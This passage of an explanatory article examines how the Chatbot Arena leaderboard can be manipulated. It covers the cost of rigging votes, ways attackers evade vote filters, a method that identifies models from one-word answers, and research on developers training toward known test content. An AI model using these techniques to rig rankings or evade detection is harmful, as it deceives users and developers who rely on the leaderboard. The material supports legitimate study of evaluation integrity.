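where N is the number of interactions. Rate limits raise the number of accounts an attacker needs, logins raise the cost of each, and puzzles that screen out bots raise the cost of each action. The most expensive obstacle for an attacker is a rule against repeated prompts, because each new prompt needs a new detector, at about $2.20. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place would then cost about $40,000, and moving it to the top about $450,000. A large developer could afford either.

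The model's own developer may avoid this cost, because it can log everything its model writes and look up each Arena answer in the log, or train the model to include a hidden pattern of words. The defences therefore work better against outsiders than against developers promoting their own models.

Another defence is to look for voters with unusual preferences. Huang and colleagues could detect an attacker who voted at random in battles without the target, but not one who followed the public ranking in those battles. Publishing slightly false ratings would expose the second attacker but would also make the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues' program was detectable at first, but when it cast about 20% of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the program lost less than 15% of its gain.

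Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote for a model whose ratings implied less than a 30% chance of winning. The program still gained six places, compared with ten without the filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes for underdogs, which makes errors in the ranking harder to correct.

Arena already had bot protection and rate limits when Huang and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, and it worked with them on further measures, including logins. In July 2025 it tightened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and its filter for questions about a model's identity, which removes less than 4%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual patterns. In early 2025 the operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but an attacker who imitates ordinary voters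 would be hard to notice.

### Identifying the models of 2026

Current models are still easy to tell apart, and a voter doesn't need to ask anything suspicious. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to everyday questions such as "Name a smell". Each model's profile records how often it gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the program adds up, over all its answers,

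log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

for every candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer before, N is how often it was asked the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose one model said "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) in five of six earlier answers, and another never did. Hearing "petrichor" again makes the first model 5.1/0.1, or 51, times as likely as the second.

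Asking twice each of ten questions chosen for how well they separate the models identified the exact model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random questions. With twenty chosen questions, accuracy rose to 95.8%. Parikh chose the questions using half of the answers and tested them on the other half, so the figures aren't inflated by tuning on the test data. The chosen questions may still work less well on models outside the 94 in the study.

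The method would face some obstacles on Arena. Parikh sent every question separately, so it is unclear how well the method would work with twenty questions in one prompt. Sending the same list repeatedly would trigger the filter for repeated prompts. Developers may give their Arena entry its own system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), and in Parikh's tests even a one-line system prompt cut accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. An attacker would also need access to an unreleased model to build a profile of it.

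Parikh designed the method to check whether companies that host models run the ones they advertise. Of 96 services tested, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One that claimed to offer Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. Arena could use a similar test to check whether the model a developer releases is the one visitors voted on, although two versions of the same model might be too similar for the test to tell apart.

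### When a developer learns what the test contains

Stopping dishonest votes would not stop a developer from training for the kind of request that Arena's visitors make. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task f has a weight μ(f), which is how much it matters to society, and a model θ is worth

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

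where f(θ) is its performance on the task. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. It announces how it will choose the test, the developer then chooses a model to maximise its expected score, and the evaluator runs the test.

Suppose three skills matter equally, and a developer must divide limited effort among them so that the squares of the three skill levels add up to 1. The best model for society has 0.58 in each skill. If the evaluator announces that it will test only the first two skills, the developer chooses 0.71, 0.71 and 0, for an average skill level of 0.47. Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps the test secret, and the developer thinks each of the first two skills has a 40% chance of being tested and the third a 20% chance. The developer's best choice is then 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, which raises the average to 0.56, even if the evaluator has no test for the third skill.

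Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed and published test can guarantee the best model for society. If the evaluator instead draws one known task at random and keeps it secret until the model is finished, the loss is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where π is the developer's belief about what the test will contain, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. The loss is zero if the developer expects the test to match what society needs. This guarantee is weak in most other cases. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula tells the evaluator nothing once TV reaches 0.25. In the example, TV is 0.13 and the formula allows a loss of 0.53B, while the actual loss is only about 0.02.

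Keeping the tasks secret also becomes less effective over time. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round, the developer gradually learns which tasks the evaluator tends to use and specialises in them. Using fewer tasks slows this down but makes the scores noisier, because their variance is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one model's scores across tasks. The remedy is to keep finding important tasks that the test lacks and add them.

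Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using 400 questions from MMLU-Pro and eight underlying skills. The evaluator knew four of the skills at first. Without corrections, the loss to society kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more questions. With corrections, it rose and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

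The paper advises evaluators to withhold a random part of their tasks and to look for gaps by collecting reports of failures in real use, auditing coverage, and checking whether different parts of a test rank models differently. An evaluator who corrects gaps faster can publish more tasks. The paper also gives a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it isn't much help for ranking models. With 400 possible tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the formula gives two tasks. The standard error of a score would then be about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too large to separate competing models.

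The results come from a simulation with no real developers, and they depend on what developers believe about a secret test. An evaluator can't observe those beliefs. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit. Arena, by contrast, shows developers a large sample of its prompts. The prompts are new each day, but developers can still learn from the sample what visitors tend to ask. Arena can't add the tasks it has missed, because its visitors decide what to ask. It could, however, give more weight to neglected kinds of prompt, or share fewer conversations with the developers it ranks.
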